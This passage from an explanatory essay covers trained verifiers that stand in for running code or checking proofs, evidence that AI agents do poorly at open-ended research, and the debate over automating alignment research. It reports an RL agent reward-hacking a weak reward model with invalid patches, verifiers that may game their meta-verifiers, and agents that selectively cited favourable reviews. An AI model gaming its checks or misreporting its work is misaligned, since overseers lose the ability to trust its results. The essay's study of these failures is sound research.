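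Even with the fix, the simulation made many mistakes. The better reward model agreed with the real tests on 77.0% of patches. Its reported precision and recall imply that it accepted about 27% of the patches that failed. Mistaken outputs during a session also led agents to solve fewer problems. An agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the problems with real outputs and 60.2% with the best simulated ones. It solved 59.4% when the simulator was GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task.

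An agent trained with reinforcement learning exploited a weaker reward model that judged patches without first reasoning through the tests. After about 20 training steps, the agent's sessions abruptly became shorter as it learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the reward model accepted. This didn't happen with the version that reasoned first. In a smaller comparison, such reasoning raised a reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

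### Proofs in ordinary language

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language. Such proofs can't be run, and translating them into Lean takes work and can introduce mistakes. Checking only the final answer can miss bad reasoning that reaches the right number, and many theorems have no number to check.

The researchers first collected 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a mostly sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. The reward was 1 − |v − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and v was the verifier's.

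This reward doesn't stop a verifier from correctly scoring a bad proof at 0 while inventing the fault it reports. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to produce criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly.

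The last part is a generator that writes a proof and then assesses it. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors, much as untrained models do when they review their own answers. If s is now the verifier's score for the proof, g the generator's own score, and m the rating of its self-assessment, the reward for a properly formatted response is

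0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |g − s|) × m.

With a perfect rating of m = 1, this gives:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator therefore receives some reward for reporting that a proof has failed, and more for repairing it. But the formula works only as well as the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, the generator receives 1.00 for agreeing and only 0.76 for pointing out the flaw.

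As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, the system produced all the new labels itself. It analysed each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any reported faults. A proof got a low label if enough analyses found a confirmed fault, and a label of 1 if none did. The system discarded unclear cases. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

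For contest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and analysed each 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Human experts graded the results:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
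| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 is well above the best human score of 90. The model's own verifier graded some of the paper's other tests, so those results are weaker evidence. On the contests, the 20 fully solved problems all passed the 64 analyses, and for the rest the model usually identified real faults in its proofs. This is a good record, but even if no wrong proof passed all 64 analyses, 20 correct proofs are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 14% among accepted proofs.

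Repeated analysis helps most when the verifier misses a flaw by chance. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, at least one of 64 would find it 96% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). But unlike Lean's kernel, the model can miss the same flaw every time because it doesn't understand why the step is wrong. If all 64 analyses miss it, the automatic labelling would mark the proof as correct for the next round of training.

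A verifier like this could help mathematicians sort through the OpenAI manuscripts that have no Lean proof. But the contest results are for problems with short solutions that experts know how to grade. They don't show how many errors the verifier would miss in research arguments, which can run to many pages and depend on other papers.

### Models that test their own code by prediction

Researchers can compare a model's check of its own program with the result of running it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* does this for competition problems. The researchers recorded real execution traces, had another model explain them in words, and discarded explanations that reached the wrong output. They trained models on the rest, then used reinforcement learning to improve the models' predictions of program outputs. After this training, a model called CWM correctly predicted 80.2% of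 the outputs of its own programs for one set of problems, compared with 57.7% for the published version.

CWM could then test its programs without running them. It predicted each program's output on the public tests, compared the prediction with the expected result, and either submitted the program or tried to fix it, up to nine times. On 282 problems, 57.8% of its first programs and 63.2% of its final ones were correct. It reached 65.3% when it used real outputs instead of predictions, so the predictions provided about 70% of the benefit of running the code. A version of CWM trained only to solve problems scored 60.8%, and compared with that version, the gain from self-checking was 2.4 points rather than 5.4.

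Without the training, the procedure lowered the published CWM's score from 49.0% to 44.2% and Qwen3-32B's from 44.7% to 34.1%. Both models often predicted the wrong output and failed to use the feedback. Even the trained model changed 5.0% of all its answers from right to wrong, compared with 10.4% from wrong to right. It also learned to repair programs from real execution feedback before switching to predictions. Its predictions are least reliable for heavy computation, such as multiplying large numbers, where an interpreter helps most. The experiments covered only single-file programs.

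### Replacing execution or checking verifiers against it

Some researchers expect trained verifiers to replace most execution. They can point to SWE-World's sessions, which were as useful for imitation as real ones, and to DeepSeekMath-V2, which kept improving after people stopped labelling its proofs. Judging an answer is often easier than producing it, and a developer can use more computation when answers get harder to judge.

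Others expect verifiers to need regular correction from real runs. Training a model against a verifier can increase the errors that the verifier misses, as can training against human reviewers. SWE-World's weaker reward model failed in this way within about 20 training steps. Software also changes, and a verifier can't reliably predict how a new version of a library behaves unless someone supplies that information or runs the new version.

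They disagree mainly about whether a verifier stays accurate on answers that training has selected to please it. A high score on a fixed set of old answers doesn't settle this. A better experiment would train copies of the same agent on the same tasks with four sources of reward:

- real tests
- a verifier that never changes
- a verifier that learns from its own labels, as in the last rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2
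- a verifier that learns from real runs of a small random sample of the agent's latest work.

At regular intervals, the researchers would run each agent's newest patches on strong hidden tests not used in training, and have maintainers review some of them. Some tasks should use libraries released after the verifiers were trained. The researchers would then measure the share of wrong patches that each verifier accepts. If that share stays low for the verifiers that see no new runs, execution could become unnecessary for much of training. If it rises for them but stays low for the one that learns from real runs, verifiers need regular correction. The share of patches that must be run also matters. If one in a hundred were enough, developers would avoid most runs even if verifiers need regular correction.

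Researchers could take a random sample of the proofs that pass all 64 analyses and have mathematicians translate them into Lean step by step. When the mathematicians couldn't translate a step, they would have to decide whether the proof was wrong or the step was just difficult to translate. Repeating this after each round of automatic labelling would show whether the verifier's mistakes were carrying over into the next round.

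## Reasoning about things that are slow or impossible to run

Mathematicians can try to translate a doubtful proof into Lean. But people also ask language models about diets, public policy and moral questions, where there may be no program to run and no formal proof to check. Before relying on execution feedback, a user should work out how much of the question it could settle.

### How far a run can reach

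| Question | What a run can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does `sorted(xs)[-2]` return 3 for [5, 5, 3]? | All of it, in milliseconds | Nothing |
| Does a new way of prompting a model make its answers less biased? | Most of it, after weeks of experiments | Whether the tests measure the kind of bias that matters |
| Should a city charge drivers to enter the centre? | Part of it, since a trial can measure traffic and revenue | Whether the charge is fair, and what drivers will do in ten years |
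| Is it wrong to break a promise if nobody will ever find out? | None of it | All of it |

Proposing an answer can be much quicker than testing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to suggest and years to test.

A model's recommendation on a driving charge might include a revenue estimate, and running Python code can check the arithmetic. A reader may then trust the whole recommendation more, even though the code didn't check the model's assumptions about drivers or its view of what is fair.

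In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. What falls into this category can change. For example, he notes that some arguments about how AI systems might deceive people were once purely theoretical, but researchers can now test parts of them on real models.

### Research ideas before and after the work

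Experts often have to judge a research idea before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much these judgments change after someone carries out the idea. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored ideas written by human experts and ideas generated by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas all proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy.

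For the new study, 43 researchers named topics they could work on, and each received a random idea on one of their topics without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen carried out a person's idea and 24 a model's. Each spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table gives average scores out of 10.

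| | Human ideas, before | Model's ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work and lower on every measure afterwards. The later differences could be chance. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But several reviewers read each paper and saw the same results, so their scores aren't independent. When each idea counts only once, none of the differences after the work is significant (p = 0.27 for effectiveness).

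The drop in scores is better evidence. Even with each idea counted once, the model's ideas lost 1.88 points on effectiveness and the human ideas lost 0.05, a significant difference (p = 0.003). Reviewers had therefore overrated the model's ideas compared with the human ones, but the study can't show which ideas were better in the end.

Reviewers changed their minds largely because they now had results. When they had only the ideas to read, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. With the finished papers, they could see, for example, that one elaborate method did little better than a simple prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons, badly chosen metrics and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned before.

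Some of the model's plans were also impractical. Six of its ideas called for human ratings of the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer praised a plan to use native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the same project for having no human ratings. Leaving out these six ideas didn't change the main result.

The gap may be different for current models and other fields, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model and prompting ideas are only a small part of research. Judging ideas from text alone still seems unreliable, though. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and letting it look up other material didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites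 may have been better, but finding out would require testing them.

### Experiments that ran but didn't answer the question

People ran the experiments in Si and colleagues' study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out whole projects. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so they couldn't have memorised the findings or looked them up. One paper was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data.

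Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for calls to the model and additional credits for running experiments. One or more of the original authors then graded each paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one bug, which was in the software that ran the agents. Some experiments also corrected the agents' mistakes. In the persona project, a comparison with a rival method overturned the draft's main claim.

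But a program runs just as well on unsuitable data, so no error message reveals the problem. The agents relied mostly on small datasets that they had chosen by hand or altered artificially, which were a poor basis for a general conclusion. In the data project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and argued that no such signal could work. The runs had shown only that those signals failed on that data, and Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the agent's conclusion "a huge leap".

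A small experiment can also miss a real effect. Suppose half of an agent's hypotheses are true, and its experiment detects a true effect 30% of the time and wrongly reports a false one 5% of the time. After a negative result, the probability that the hypothesis is true is still

0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%.

An experiment that detected 90% of true effects would lower the probability to about 10%. These rates are invented, but the agents did abandon ideas because of this kind of evidence. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never started over, even though they left more than half of their model budget unspent.

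Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, but newer models may do better.

### Wei's claim about verifiable tasks

Wei has a general explanation for why models might be better at engineering than at research. He claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it, and calls this the verifier's law. He lists five properties that make training easier:

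- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them.

The main reason is that training then gets more information from more attempts. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers had needed 103 hours of expert work to check, like the projects in Si and colleagues' study, the total would have been about 546 million hours.

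Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have now solved most of them. He also cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and automatically tests solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. He expects that within a few years models will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, also considers verifiability the best predictor of what models will learn to do well.

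One objection to Wei's prediction is that the record of solved benchmarks contains few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with, since Wei says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The prediction is also hard to disprove, because anyone can say that an unsolved problem wasn't solvable.

People may also disagree about what to verify. Wei says any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works, but a layperson won't notice a security hole or know whether the site can handle a million visitors. Keles, whose post on verification Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

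Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own test, such as a coding task with test cases, from those that need an answer key, such as competition maths. A developer can train a model on maths problems with known answers, but a user with a new problem has no key to check the model's answer against.

Models also learn hard-to-verify skills from human writing. Carlsmith thinks frontier models are better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. If he is right, the difficulty of verifying a skill limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it more than whether a model can have it at all.

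### Whether skills carry over to tasks without a check

If Wei is right, it matters a lot whether training on verifiable tasks also improves performance on other tasks. Skills can carry over between similar tasks, as when training on competition problems improved a Llama model's score on HumanEval. But HumanEval has tests too, so this doesn't show that the model would get better at choosing a research question.

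Kirgis and colleagues' trial runs provide weak evidence that extended reasoning helps with open-ended work. Opus 4.8 at first ran without it, skimmed the literature, and wrote papers too poor to send to the graders. Its literature reviews and writing improved in later runs with extended reasoning. If Anthropic trained this reasoning mostly on problems with checkable answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, some of that skill may have carried over to open-ended work. However, the researchers also changed the agents' software between the two sets of runs, and the better papers were still far from acceptable.

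The agents were good at engineering, where commands return results, but poor at deciding what would count as convincing evidence, which suggests that any carry-over was limited. But this compares two skills in the same model. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train copies of a model with and without executable tasks and compare their work on open-ended questions.

Even then, someone would have to judge that work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when nobody can reliably evaluate a task, developers have to predict, rather than directly measure, how well skills will carry over to it.

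Using questions that will be answered later partly gets around this. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict from past results whether a research idea will work. Researchers could check these predictions against the results of new experiments, but only for ideas that somebody eventually tests.

### Scoring by written criteria

When there is nothing to run, a person or a model can score an answer against written criteria, as the trained judges of prose proofs do. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a model reviewer that received only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. It found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, including the hand-picked data, and it never recommended acceptance.

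This doesn't show that the reviewer could recognise good research. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The reviewer was also too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human graders firmly rejected. It listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important.

A simple average of criteria has the same problem. A paper that meets nine out of ten criteria scores 90%, even if the one it fails is that its conclusions must follow from the evidence. A developer can make that criterion compulsory, but must know in advance which faults are serious enough to fail a paper.

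The agents mostly responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This made the papers more accurate but no more useful, and a reward based on the criteria could encourage more of these changes. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports although the other reviewers disagreed.

Experts who use a review form also often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and rerunning the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Criteria clarify what reviewers should look for, but reviewers still have to decide whether a paper meets them.

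### The dispute over automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many AI companies plan to automate much of it, and researchers disagree about whether people could tell if the results were wrong.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that worked on ten measurable alignment failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five benchmarks.

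For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of the n results, which is the nth root of their product. Suppose a method raises two benchmarks from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves a third at 0.6. The three results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the overall score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.33. An agent therefore has to improve every benchmark to score above 0.

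For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents hadn't seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to provoke misconduct, they nearly always did better than no retraining. When the agents had only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and human researchers achieved 20%. The comparison favours the agents because their result was the best of roughly 150 methods, while the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

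The retraining also reduced the ability to follow instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. These methods still passed the check for lost abilities because the test was too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had used that audit to choose the training data, so the trained model might score lower on an independent test.

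Carlsmith makes a strong case for building on experimental work. Much alignment research is experimental, and people have a good record of evaluating experimental science. Agents could quickly run many alignment experiments, including ones on how to supervise other agents and predict their behaviour. The results would help people evaluate the conceptual work that they can't test directly.

He also points out that the agents only need to match the best human experts at first. If people can't recognise good alignment research at that level, they would struggle to solve the problem without AI too. But people usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do good research, and they may lack such a reason with an AI system.

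John Wentworth is more pessimistic in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He compares the user to a client who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A client who doesn't see why this is impossible can't tell a good expert from a bad one. Trial and error won't help, because the client doesn't notice the failures.

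In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan. The model produces the text most likely to follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model and finds no sign of deception, so their manager trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer is unrelated to what the plan would cause. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

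A review published with Wentworth's essay replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing one, so people can still benefit from work they couldn't have done themselves. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* describes the worry that the difference may be small. It cites a 2021 debate between two prominent researchers about how suddenly AI would advance, in which onlookers couldn't tell who was right.

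Bowkis and colleagues argue that serious errors could go unnoticed even if the agents aren't trying to mislead anyone. Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss, and it did so even when reviewers were judging programs they could run.

People can also combine correct results wrongly. Suppose five studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has an independent 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all five are misleading is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But suppose all five assume that the model can't recognise a test. If there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and invalidates them all, the chance that all five are misleading is at least 5%. Agents that have the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

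In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment research, people may discover a mistake only after they have released a dangerous system.

Chen and colleagues don't resolve this worry. They chose failures with benchmarks partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Another version of their paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents would also have no goal to work towards if nobody had learned to measure the failure.

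The evidence so far supports automating experiments that have good measurements more than it supports trusting agents' conceptual arguments. Carlsmith's plan depends on the experiments making those arguments easier to judge, and nobody has yet shown that they do. Researchers could test part of the plan by recording how people and models judge arguments about future systems, then running the relevant experiments once those systems exist. They would need a secure environment, and this test wouldn't help with arguments that make no testable prediction.
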